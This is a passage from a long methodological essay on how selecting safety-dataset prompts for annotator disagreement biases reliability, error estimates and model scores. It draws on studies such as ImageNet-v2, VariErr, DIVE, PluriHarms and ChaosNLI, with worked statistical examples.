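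The paper compares picking split votes to picking coins from two piles, one of fair coins and one of coins rigged to always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time, about one fair coin in a thousand will be kept along with the rigged ones. Those ten flips can't distinguish it from a rigged coin, but ten more almost certainly would.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let the true selection frequencies in the candidate pool follow a Beta(α, β) curve, from a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and let those in the target set follow Beta(α+1, β), which leans higher. If n annotators rate each candidate and the builder matches on their ratings, the true frequencies of the chosen photographs follow this mixture:

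n/(n+α+β) × target curve + (α+β)/(n+α+β) × pool curve.

With α and β both equal to 2, a builder with 5 annotators per photograph gets a set that is 56% target and 44% unfiltered pool. The pool's share falls to 29% with 10 annotators and 9% with 40, but it stays above zero for any finite number. The 828 selected prompts resemble this mixture, in that a quarter of them came from the consensus part of the pool.

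Engstrom and colleagues then collected new ratings from 40 annotators per photograph. In the original ratings, ImageNet-v2 had looked slightly better than ImageNet, with an average selection frequency of 73% against 71%. In the new ratings it looked worse, with 80.7% against 85.2%. Both averages rose, probably because the team paid more and screened the annotators. This change in procedure is unlikely to explain why the order reversed, because annotators saw photographs from both datasets mixed together and couldn't tell which dataset each came from.

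The original ratings contain the same bias. When the team chose photographs using five of each candidate's ratings, the average frequency was 2 to 3 points lower in the remaining ratings than in those five. Classifiers' accuracy also dropped more when the matching used fewer ratings per photograph, by about 14 points with five ratings and 12 with ten.

In another test, they used some ratings to remove poor candidates from the pool and others for matching. The resulting set had nearly the same average frequency in the matching votes as a set drawn from the full pool, but classifiers scored about 3 points higher on it. The same votes can therefore mean different things in different pools. Similarly, a 3–2 split is much stronger evidence that a prompt is contested when contested prompts are common.

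After correcting for the bias, the team estimated that only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. This estimate comes from a fitted model of the true frequencies. Two methods that rely less on such modelling left 5.7 and 4.6 points unexplained. The exact size of the unexplained part is therefore uncertain, but by all three estimates, noisy selection accounts for at least half of the drop.

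Selecting for agreement and selecting for disagreement produce opposite biases. The ImageNet-v2 team selected photographs for high agreement, and people agreed on them less than the votes had suggested. When a builder selects prompts for disagreement, people agree on them more than the votes suggested. In both cases, the selected items are more typical of the pool than their votes made them appear.

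### An older warning from active learning

Developers met a related problem when they let models choose their own training data. In active learning, a model picks the unlabelled examples it expects to learn most from, often those it is least certain about, and people label them. Query by committee is one version. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested eight active learning methods with five models on four sets of questions about pictures in *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021). Overall, the methods did no better than random selection, and they sometimes did worse.

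The team found that the methods kept selecting questions that the models never learned to answer. Some required reading words in the picture, and some required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's bonnet stands for. Others didn't give enough information, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. Questions the models couldn't learn made up 25–30% of the examples in these datasets. The models stayed uncertain about these questions even after seeing many of them, so methods that selected for uncertainty kept choosing them. When the researchers removed half of the pool, consisting mainly of these questions, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less.

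The developers wanted questions that were hard but useful and ranked them by uncertainty, which was also high for questions that taught the models nothing. The selection problem is similar to the one in the worked pool, although these questions aren't noise in the same sense, because labelling errors were rare in the data.

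## How much of the selected disagreement is real?

If a prompt still splits a hundred new annotators, the split can't be due to chance in who voted, but it could still come from a mistake that many people make. Researchers can't tell such a mistake from a sincere minority view by votes alone, so they have asked annotators for their reasons, had the same people label items again, looked for patterns in who disagrees with whom, and fitted statistical models to the answers. The most direct test used language-inference items that had already split annotators and found that about one label in seven was an error, but the evidence on safety prompts is less direct.

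### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used 500 MNLI items drawn at random from ChaosNLI, a collection of items on which annotators had disagreed and which Nie and colleagues had relabelled. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics gave each item every label they thought fitted and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

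The team counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it stood by their own explanation. The annotators had given 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and 129 (14.7%) were errors. One item asked whether the Jesuit presence in Asia had helped to win converts. An annotator marked this as definitely correct, but their explanation was about a speaker who does not understand and seems to belong to a different item. All four annotators later rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

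Errors make up a larger share of the apparent disagreement than of the labels as a whole. Every item needs one label, so roughly 378 of the 878 labels were extras, which make an item look contested. Removing the 129 errors leaves about 249 extras, or two-thirds. If at least two of the other three annotators must instead accept a label, only about 142 extras remain, or 38%. Removing the explanations that their own writers rejected raised inter-rater reliability from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only those that the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69.

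The answer therefore depends on who judges the explanations. In one item, the context gives a newspaper price that "might be as low as" 5 or 6 cents, and the statement is that the price can reach $5. One annotator called this definitely incorrect because the context mentions cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. Other annotators can also reject a view that its holder still defends. On a safety task, annotators who see nothing wrong with the comedy routine about saying grace might reject a believer's objection, however sincere it is. Their verdict would measure how popular the objection was, so an annotator's verdict on their own work is the safer test of error.

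### Finding the errors without a second round

A second round of judging is expensive, so Weber-Genzel's team also tested cheaper ways to find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least likely to be wrong. The team scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100% if every error ranks above every valid label and about 14.7% for a random order.

| Labels ranked as most suspicious | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
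|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Those that the best older automatic method flagged | 22.8% | 24 |
| Those whose explanations GPT-4 found least convincing | 31.3% | 46 |
| Those with the fewest of ChaosNLI's 100 votes | 32.5% | 35 |
| Those that the fewest of the four annotators gave | 40.8% | 42 |
| Those with the fewest approvals from the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 |

The 100 labels that were least popular with ChaosNLI's annotators included only 35 errors. For the other 65, at least one trained annotator had given the label, explained it and stood by it a month later. A builder who discards rare votes as mistakes would therefore throw away many valid minority readings.

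GPT-4 did much better than the older methods, which learned from the labels alone, without the explanations. The best result, 50.4%, came from ranking labels by how many of the four annotators gave them and breaking ties with an older automatic method.

The GPT-4 result dates from 2024. In *EVADE* (2025), language models write reasons for each possible label and then score how well each reason supports it. This covers more explanations than the human version with less human work, and it gave better predictions of how people's labels spread. But it tests whether someone could defend a label, not whether the annotator who chose it had a good reason. A model might write a plausible case for marking the question about the Python process unsafe, even if the annotator only noticed the word "kill".

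Human explanations also have weaknesses. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report how they reached a decision and make up a reason afterwards. Having to write a reason probably also makes annotators more careful, so the error rate may be higher among people who only click a button. The annotators in DIVE, the set of prompt–image pairs, left 5,372 optional comments, about one for every six responses. A similar test on safety could start with those comments.

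### What divides people in these items

Another approach is to examine the items themselves for anything that could have divided people. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, sorted 400 of ChaosNLI's MNLI items into ten categories of possible cause, which they grouped into three classes:

| Class | Example | Items with causes only in this class |
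|---|---|---|
| Uncertain meaning | Does a venue that squeezed in 40,000 people hold "many"? | 246 |
| Gaps in the guidelines | Do two sentences refer to the same prime minister? | 69 |
| Annotators' habits | The statement adds "said the report", and people overlook it | 53 |

Another 21 items had causes in more than one class. For the last 11, or about 3%, the researchers found no reason for people to disagree, and on average 84 out of 100 people had given each item the same label.

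The share of items split by noise alone is probably higher than 3%, because an item can contain an ambiguity that affects hardly anyone's label. In eight of the ten categories, between an eighth and a quarter of the items got the same label from at least 80 of the 100 annotators. One item asked whether "technological advances come in waves" implies that advances in electronics do. Electronics is only one kind of technology, so the inference is open to doubt, but 82 people said yes. Finding a possible cause of disagreement is also a matter of judgement, and two linguists who categorised 110 further items reached a reliability of 0.69.

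The scheme has no category for disagreements over values, which rarely affect whether one sentence follows from another. Its three classes therefore cover the grandmother's bank account, an unclear policy and the stuck Python process, but not the comedy routine. This means the proportions can't apply to safety prompts.

### Asking the same person twice

In the earlier pool of 10,000 prompts with 5% slips, two annotators disagree 9.5% of the time on consensus prompts and half the time on contested ones. One person asked twice gives different answers only if exactly one of the two votes is a slip, which has a probability of

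2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%,

whether the prompt is contested or not. The gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers measures how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

A builder has to collect repeat judgements to use this test, but most of the studies discussed so far did not collect them. PRISM has a few repeat judgements of identical chatbot replies, but the two copies were usually on screen together.

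The second round of VariErr, the dataset from Weber-Genzel's team, comes closer to a repeat, although the annotators judged explanations instead of labelling the items again. After a month or more, they upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. That figure could be too high if people readily accept a plausible sentence, or too low if the other annotators' explanations changed their minds.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these judgements in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found that the four annotators differed widely in how often they rejected their own labels. In their model, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own labels, one who is a standard deviation less consistent rejects about 21%, and one who is a standard deviation more consistent rejects about 2%. The item being labelled made almost no difference. With only four annotators these figures are rough,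 but they suggest that an average slip rate can hide one or two people who make most of the slips.

The same analysis shows why disagreeing with the majority is weak evidence of error. Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, but the annotators who gave them had about a third lower odds of rejecting them later. Annotators apparently stood by their own readings of ambiguous items even when others disagreed. The ninefold figure is partly circular, since Chew's team used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous. That circularity does not as easily explain the lower odds of self-rejection.

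A repeat test catches only errors that annotators don't repeat. The DICES annotators who judged the user's behaviour instead of the chatbot's reply would probably have given the same wrong answer a month later. A changed answer can also come from honest doubt rather than carelessness. Someone who can't tell whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is sarcastic may read it carefully on two days and answer differently each time.

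### Looking for groups that agree among themselves

If people of one background agree with each other more than with everyone else, some of the disagreement probably has a cause they share, because independent mistakes shouldn't produce that pattern. Rastogi and colleagues looked for this pattern in DIVE, where 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity had rated how harmful the pairs were, with a reliability of only 0.24.

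For each group they computed a group association index:

agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else.

The index divides the reliability score for agreement among a group's members by the score for their agreement with outsiders. If those scores are 0.30 and 0.24, the index is 0.30/0.24 = 1.25. An index of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with one another.

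Most of the values were close to 1. Women scored 1.04, men 0.98 and East Asian annotators 0.98. The highest values were 1.39 for Black annotators aged 18 to 27 and 1.30 for Black annotators aged 28 to 43. Several other groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but testing dozens of groups will produce some such results by chance. After correction for this, only those two groups and Black annotators as a whole (1.12) remained significant. No combination of age and gender stood out.

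Differences in the ratings themselves were also small. If one Black and one White annotator rate how harmful a pair is to them, the Black annotator gives the higher score with a probability of 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. When annotators estimated how harmful other people would find the pair, the race and gender figures fell to 0.53 and 0.52.

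Small average differences can still change verdicts on particular items. Rastogi's team repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, as a typical safety evaluation might. Of the 450 bias pairs, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the remaining annotators would usually have passed.

A group can have a high index without having distinctive values. Suppose two groups hold the same views but one makes fewer mistakes, so that agreement is 0.36 within that group and 0.25 within the other. In a simple model of random error, agreement between them is √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30, which gives the more careful group an index of 1.2 and the other 0.83. Rastogi's team excluded people who failed attention checks, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it. A shared habit of choosing higher numbers can also raise a group's index,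 because it lowers agreement with outsiders.

An index near 1 doesn't show that the disagreement is noise, either. If the comedy routine divides every ethnic group and age group evenly, all of the disagreement could be sincere and the index would still be 1. The index detects only differences that follow the categories the researchers recorded. They didn't record religion, for example, which might matter more for that prompt than age does.

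### What explains the ratings in PluriHarms

Li and colleagues recorded much more about the 100 people who rated the prompts in PluriHarms: ten demographic facts and 21 psychological measures, including moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI. They then tested how much of the variation in the ratings each kind of information could explain.

| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
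| Features of the prompts | 27.3% |
| Traits of the annotators | 2.3% |
| Traits of the annotators and combinations of those traits | 6.9% |

The 27% reflects people in general giving higher ratings to some kinds of prompt, such as those involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, so it does not measure disagreement. The figures for people's traits are more relevant to the question. Ratings were higher among people who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and people with more education.

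Annotators' traits can explain only how high or low a person rates in general, unless the analysis also includes interactions between traits and prompts. Li's team tested such interactions separately and found that ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation all affected how much harm to children raised a rating. The effects were small, and with 15,000 ratings even a slight effect can be statistically significant.

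Li and colleagues argue that the 2.3% looks small because most of the variation lies between prompts, which leaves little for traits to explain. That's a fair point about the percentage, but it doesn't show that the rest of the disagreement is sincere. Age, politics and a few questionnaires may miss most of what matters about a person's values, or much of the remaining variation may be noise.

### Predicting one person's ratings

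Li's team then left traits aside and had language models predict a person's ratings of 50 prompts from that person's ratings of the other 100. In a second version, they gave the models everyone's average ratings instead. With the 0–100 scale converted to 0–1, GPT-4.1's average error was 0.196 with the person's own ratings and 0.254 with the averages. GPT-5 did about the same.

This is good evidence that the ratings aren't random, because nobody could predict the answers of a person who clicked at random any better by seeing more of them. But it doesn't show that the models learned people's values. Consider two invented annotators who put three prompts in the same order:

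| Prompt | Annotator A | Annotator B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Moderate | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Severe | 50 | 100 | 75 |

Predictions based on the averages are off by 5, 15 and 25 points for each person, or 15 on average. A model that has learned that A uses only the lower half of the scale can predict both people's ratings perfectly, even though their values may not differ.

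One of Li's comparisons is tentative evidence that scale habits explain some of the improvement. When GPT-4.1 received a written summary of a person's values instead of the 100 ratings, its error was 0.233, so the summary gave less than half the improvement that the ratings did. Li and colleagues conclude that such summaries miss some of the factors behind people's judgements, and a summary of values would leave out which part of the scale a person favours. The comparison of methods has no baseline that uses only the average and spread of each person's ratings. Such a baseline would show how much of the improvement came from scale habits.

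The remaining error of about 20 points is also hard to interpret because each person rated each prompt only once. A surprising rating could be a slip or a sincere view that the model failed to predict. If people's second ratings usually differed from their first by 20 points, the models would already be about as accurate as anyone could expect. If the usual difference were 5 points, most of the error would come from stable views that the models hadn't learned.

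### Putting the sources into one model

The framework that Chew and colleagues propose explains why single ratings leave this open. It borrows from survey research, where statisticians have long separated people's true answers from errors in recording them. The label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on:

- μ_j + δ_ij, the reading that people in general share plus this annotator's own stable departure from it
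- β_j, how difficult or ambiguous the item is for everyone
- ρ_i, the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness
- σ_ijt, passing influences such as fatigue

Label variation comes mainly from δ_ij, and random slips come mainly from σ_ijt. When each annotator sees an item only once, the two terms always appear together, so no analysis of the votes alone can separate them.

Chew's team tried the framework on VariErr, where each annotator had judged everyone's explanations. They estimated how much each source contributed to whether a judge accepted an explanation:

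| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| The writer | 0.02 |

They conclude that disagreement in VariErr looks more like label variation than like error around a single truth, though they call this evidence rather than proof. The table supports a weaker conclusion. They expected a task with individual truths to show much larger variances for the writer and the pairing than for the item, but both are smaller. The largest source of variance is strictness, and a judge who rejects more explanations of every kind doesn't necessarily read any particular item differently. In four of the 16 pairings, people also judge their own explanations, so part of the 0.23 may come from a tendency to approve of one's own work.

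The table also omits the model's unexplained variation. In this kind of model, statisticians conventionally set it at π²/3, or about 3.29, which is 58% of the total. The model has no term for one judge's view of one particular item, so the unexplained variation includes sincere differences of that kind as well as chance.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) applies a similar division to model annotators. It separates errors caused by task ambiguity from random errors, which better training or settings might reduce, and estimates the ambiguity using a small round of human labelling.

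### Working out each annotator's rules

The variances in Chew's model show where disagreement arises but not what it is about. Oesterling's team tried to find that out by inferring the rules that would produce each annotator's labels. For one safety dataset, a language model listed 483 concepts that might matter, such as ammunition, and an automatic tagger marked which ones appeared in each text. A simple model then learned which concepts, or combinations of concepts, led an annotator to answer "unsafe".

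As a check, the researchers told one model annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The fitted rules correctly showed this difference. The rules also matched between 71% and 83% of the labels that five ordinary model annotators gave to texts not used in the fitting. The remaining labels could be slips, or judgements too subtle for a list of concepts to capture.

Each pair of model annotators disagreed on 10–20% of the items in the BeaverTails dataset. Models don't get tired, so fatigue can't explain this, but they may have applied different standards because the dataset came without detailed labelling guidelines. Oesterling and colleagues estimate that a new set of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of its labels. They assumed that people would disagree at least as much as the models did, and didn't relabel any items.

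The team compared each human annotator's rules in DICES with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Besides the people who had judged the user's behaviour, they found some who marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and others who objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either case, so both objections were reasonable.

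These findings show that a consistent disagreement is not necessarily a valid one. Annotators can judge the wrong part of the conversation as consistently as they object to a change of subject. Both patterns could reappear in a repeat test and help a model predict the annotator's next answer, but only the first is an annotation error. Telling them apart requires comparing the rule the annotator follows with the instructions. Oesterling's team also acknowledges that its method identifies what annotators disagree about but not why. An annotator who dislikes follow-up questions might have different values, estimate the risk differently, or have had a bad experience with chatbots.

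### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) combined ratings with interviews to find out why experts disagree. Three psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then scored 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than on attention disorders, so the disagreement was not confined to trivial cases.

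Reliability was lowest for whether the chatbot had made its limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 on this factor, while psychiatrist A spread scores over 3, 4 and 5. A's score made little difference to C's. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A scored 4, but that is close to C's rate for all replies, so it is weak evidence that the two were directly opposed.

In the interview, C explained that a reply deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and C had been surprised at how few did. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are defensible, and the rubric had evidently left room for them. The scores alone could not have shown whether C was applying a different standard, being careless, or just tending to score low. Adjusting for personal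 scale habits would have erased the difference between the two standards, which is the danger that Kirk and colleagues warned about in PRISM.

In the interviews, A also put avoiding direct harm first, B, the third psychiatrist, cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari's team concludes that the disagreement reflects these clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. This is convincing for the factor about limits, where C's stated rule accounts for the scores, but less so for the other seven factors. The interviews came after the rating, so the psychiatrists may have described their general outlook rather than what had guided each score.

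Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement about harm may come from reading the scale in opposite directions. C gave the highest harm scores, which Jafari's team takes as a sign that C thought the replies more dangerous than the others did. But the description of the rubric has 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean that C thought them the safest. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the team couldn't check how often they would have disagreed with themselves.

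## What does a dataset selected for disagreement measure?

Suppose a dataset builder discards prompts on which annotators differed only by mistake, and keeps only those on which careful annotators disagree. If a chatbot refuses 40% of these prompts, there is no reason to expect it to refuse 40% of ordinary requests, because the dataset excludes most of what people ordinarily ask. The same limitation applies to rates of harmful answers and of annotator disagreement.

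Labels can change much more often among split items than across a whole dataset. When Nie and colleagues relabelled split items from the language-inference datasets SNLI and MNLI, the majority label changed on 25% and 32% of them, respectively. Those changes affected only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. The smaller figures are minimums, since they didn't relabel the other items and some of those majority labels might have changed too.

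### Low reliability as a product of the rule

Reliability depends on the items as well as on the annotators. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, define it as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here τ² is the variance of the items' true scores, and σ² is the variance among the scores that different people give the same item. Narrowing the range of items lowers τ² and therefore reliability, even though people rate exactly as before.

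The researchers demonstrated this with grant proposals. Reviewers' reliability was 0.34 over 2,076 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health and 0.37 over 72 proposals that another agency handled. When the researchers kept only the best-rated two-thirds of proposals, or fewer, the standard estimate of reliability fell to zero in both sets. An earlier study had found zero reliability among 25 funded proposals, and other writers had cited that result as evidence that peer review is arbitrary.

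Selecting for disagreement lowers reliability in two ways. It removes the clear items at both ends, which reduces τ², and it keeps the items on which people vary most, which raises σ². The vote counts that Rastogi and colleagues published for DIVE make it possible to measure the effect. One common formula for reliability is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

| Votes of the five policy annotators | Two annotators disagree | Expected by chance | Reliability |
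|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,219 pairs in the pool | 10.4% | 49.7% | 0.79 |
| The 1,000 pairs in DIVE | 29.1% | 41.1% | 0.29 |

Both rows use the same original votes, with "unsure" counted as "not unsafe", so the whole drop from 0.79 to 0.29 comes from the selection. If the same annotators voted again on the selected items, they would probably agree somewhat more, because the selection rule also picked items on which they had split by chance. The reliability of 0.24 among the members of the public who later rated DIVE is therefore weak evidence that they were careless. It also doesn't measure how much people disagree about generated images in general.

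### Scoring a model by majority vote

Contested items also make a poor answer key. Suppose 60% of careful people would call each item in a test unsafe, and the builder takes the majority of five votes as the correct answer. The chance that at least three of the five voters come from the other 40% is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

The key therefore has the minority's answer on 32% of the items. A model that always gives the true majority answer scores 68%. A model that gives it 90% of the time scores

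0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.32 ≈ 65%.

A real gap of 10 points has shrunk to less than 4. The effect fades quickly as people agree more:

| People who would say "unsafe" | Key has the minority answer | Score of the model that is always right | Score of the model that is right 90% of the time | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 68% | 65% | 3.7 |
| 70% | 16% | 84% | 77% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 6% | 94% | 85% | 8.8 |
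| 90% | 1% | 99% | 89% | 9.8 |

A smaller gap takes more items to detect. For the gap between these two models to be twice its standard error, it takes about 36 items with a perfect key and about 300 with the key in the top row.

The answer key is even less reliable if it comes from the same votes that selected the items. In a 3–2 split, four votes cancel out and the fifth determines the result, so the annotators' majority is no more reliable than one person's vote. If 60% of people would say "unsafe", the key is then wrong about what most people would say 40% of the time. Against this key, the two models score 60% and 58%.

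A model's score can also change because someone changed the labels it is scored against. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) tested the same image classifiers against original and new labels for pictures of handwritten digits. The scores changed only on the digits that people did not label unanimously.

### Scoring against the spread of labels

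An alternative is to have the model predict what share of people would choose each label, and compare its prediction with the votes. In Kohli's example, people split 62–25–13 over three labels for an item. A model that predicts exactly those shares has described people's views perfectly, but a conventional test of confidence rates it as underconfident because the test assumes the majority label is certain.

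Kohli trained one version of a model on majority labels and another on the full spread of 100 labels. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 77% and 78%, but which version looked better calibrated depended on the labels used for comparison. The version trained on majority labels had a lower calibration error on the conventional measure, at 0.036 against 0.098, but a higher one when Kohli measured calibration against the spread of people's labels, at 0.090 against 0.031.

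Scoring against the spread can work even with few votes, provided that the measure is suitable. Let p be the share of all people who would say "unsafe", q the share the model predicts, and s the share among n randomly chosen voters. The average squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

The second term is the same for every model, so on average it doesn't change the gap between two models. With p = 0.6 and five votes, it adds 0.048 to every model's error, so a perfect model has an error of 0.048 instead of 0. Setting n to 1 gives the error against individual people, and a perfect model's error is then 0.24. Scoring against individuals therefore ranks models the same way, and a builder can also average the errors separately for each group of people.

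Annotators' votes are a fair test of a model's predictions only if those votes weren't used to select the prompts. Suppose the question about the stuck Python process got into the dataset because two tired annotators out of five called it unsafe. Scored against those votes, a model that correctly predicts that almost nobody would object is off by about 40 points, while one that predicts a 60–40 split appears perfect.

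Other measures need more labels per item. In Kohli's experiments, a model trained on about 10 labels per item matched people's label shares nearly as well as one trained on 100, but it took 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about most. These figures cover only the training labels. Kohli tested every version against 100 labels per item, which few safety datasets have.

Some researchers adjust small vote counts instead. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) rescored hate-speech classifiers on 1,200 items with three to six annotators each. One method turned k positive votes out of n into a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). An item with three positive votes out of five gets 4/7, or 0.57, so a classifier that flags it is credited with 0.57 of a correct detection and 0.43 of a false alarm. On split items, this is fairer to the classifier than marking each answer right or wrong.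 But an item with no positive votes out of five still gets 1/7. If a test contained 1,000 such items, all plainly harmless, a classifier that correctly flagged none of them would be scored as missing about 143 hateful items.

No scoring method can show whether a minority vote was sincere. If annotators repeat a mistake in new votes, a model that predicts the mistake scores better than one that doesn't. The vote shares also describe only the people who voted. A chatbot that predicts a 60–40 split perfectly still has to either answer the request or refuse it.

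### A pattern that disappeared in the full collections

Selection can also change which kinds of item seem to divide people. For example, in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) asked whether certain words make people disagree about what a sentence implies. "Some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" doesn't imply "no animals bark". Words such as "no", "few", "most" and "only" change which inferences are safe, so annotators might find statements containing them harder to judge.

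Choi used an automatic tagger to search the 3,113 relabelled SNLI and MNLI items of ChaosNLI for such words, and it found them in 555 statements. If one item is drawn at random from those and another from the rest, the item with such a word is 28 percentage points more likely to have the higher entropy than the lower. But all of these items were in ChaosNLI because their original annotators had disagreed about them.

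In July 2026, Choi planned a second study, *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, to look for the pattern in the full collections. Choi used the same tagger, but most of these items had only their original five labels, so Choi sorted them into four levels of agreement (no majority, three votes, four or five). Before running the analysis, Choi predicted in writing that items with these words would show less agreement, and set 10 points as the smallest difference worth attention.

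| Collection | Items with the words | Items without | Difference in agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 551 | 9,435 | +3.2 points | −1.1 to +7.5 |
| MNLI, main set | 3,329 | 6,671 | +4.5 points | +2.4 to +6.6 |
| MNLI, second set | 3,402 | 6,544 | +5.9 points | +3.8 to +7.9 |

A positive figure means that annotators agreed more on items with the words, the opposite of the prediction. Four other comparisons, which left out items with no majority or merged the two main collections, gave differences of 3.0 to 5.8 points in the same direction. All seven differences were below the 10-point threshold. In the main MNLI set, the words appeared in 31% of the items with a three-vote majority and 35% of the unanimous ones.

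Choi also checked whether tagging errors could explain the result. Simulated random errors made the differences smaller rather than creating them. Choi then tagged 200 statements by hand and matched the tagger on 87.5% of them. In a first attempt without written definitions, Choi had matched the tagger on only 13.5% because Choi was judging a different property of the sentences.

Selection could create such a pattern. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 prompts about religion and 1,000 about computing. People split evenly on 100 of the religion prompts and agree completely on the other 900. On every computing prompt, one person in 40 disagrees with the rest. Two people picked at random then disagree about 5% of the time on either subject. If five people label each prompt and a rule selects the prompts that split 3–2, it will select about 62 religion prompts and 6 computing prompts. New annotators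 will disagree 50% of the time on the selected religion prompts and 5% on the selected computing prompts, so religion will look ten times as divisive as computing to anyone who sees only the selected set.

Choi concludes that the original pattern plausibly exists only among low-agreement items. The evidence is only suggestive, because the measure of disagreement changed along with the items, from entropy over 100 labels to a much coarser four-level scale based on five votes. Choi argues that a coarse measure should shrink a difference, not reverse it. That is reasonable, but Choi also considers the reversed differences too small to count, so the main finding is that a coarse measure did not detect the pattern.

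The original pattern may also have been weaker than it looked. MNLI items contain more words like "no" and "few" than SNLI items and have higher entropy overall, so part of the 28-point difference comes from combining the two collections. Within MNLI, the difference between ordinary statements and those with such words was 11 points. In an October 2026 revision, Choi called the size of the effect uncertain, because it could shrink to almost nothing if tagging errors were related to entropy.

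One person did both studies, including the hand-tagging, and recorded the plan in a personal repository instead of an outside registry. Collecting 100 labels for a random sample of the full collections could separate the effect of selection from the effect of changing the measure.

### The gap between experts and the public

Safety researchers have drawn conclusions from selected sets in a similar way. In their 2024 paper on the images that became DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues report that 25% of the images were rated safe by most policy annotators but unsafe by the public. They suggest the policy may have gaps, especially for bias.

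The selection rule favoured these cases because it prioritised disagreement between the policy annotators and the participant. Pairs with at most two "unsafe" votes from policy annotators make up 47% of the pool but 76% of the set (759 of 1,000 pairs). If the 25% means 250 of the 1,000 pairs, the public objected to about a third of those 759. At the same rate, such objections would cover about 15% of the pool. This is a rough guess, because the 759 are not a random sample of such pairs.

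The selection may also help explain a contrast that the paper draws with DICES. Experts called more items unsafe than the other annotators did in DICES, but fewer in the image dataset. The paper discusses whether images are more open to interpretation than text. But experts can be stricter than the public only on items they call unsafe, and the selection rule had removed most of those from the image dataset, whereas DICES had a balanced sample.

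The team kept the higher of each annotator's two scores, for harm to themselves and harm to others, and took the most common result for each image as the public's verdict. An annotator who was not offended but thought that someone else might be would therefore count toward "unsafe". On average, about 15 of the 32 annotators who rated an image gave the most common score, so the public's verdict often matched the scores of less than half of them.

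The 2025 paper by Rastogi and colleagues reports how often policy annotators missed images that the public found harmful. The selection rule inflates this rate because pairs that most policy annotators had passed had a 31% chance of selection overall, compared with 9% for pairs that most had flagged. If policy annotators had missed 20 out of every 100 harmful images in the pool, the selected set would contain about 6 of those 20 and 7 of the other 80, and the miss rate would appear to be 47%.

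Two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, also missed many of the bias images. Their ratings weren't used to select the images, so their results are better evidence of a blind spot than the policy annotators' results. The selection still affects them, though, because a classifier that tends to agree with the policy annotators will tend to miss the same images.

### Weighting the selected items

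Survey statisticians have a standard way to undo uneven selection. They divide each selected item's result by its inclusion probability, so that an item with a 1 in 10 chance of selection stands for ten items in the pool. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 prompts, of which 100 split their annotators and 900 did not. A builder draws 90 at random from each group and finds out how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer:

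| Earlier votes | Prompts in the pool | Prompts selected | Inclusion probability | Harmful answers found | Estimated harmful answers in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 36 | 36 / 0.9 = 40 |
| Unanimous | 900 | 90 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 / 0.1 = 90 |

The chatbot gave harmful answers to 45 of the 180 selected prompts, or 25%. The weighted estimate for the pool is (40 + 90)/1,000, or 13%.

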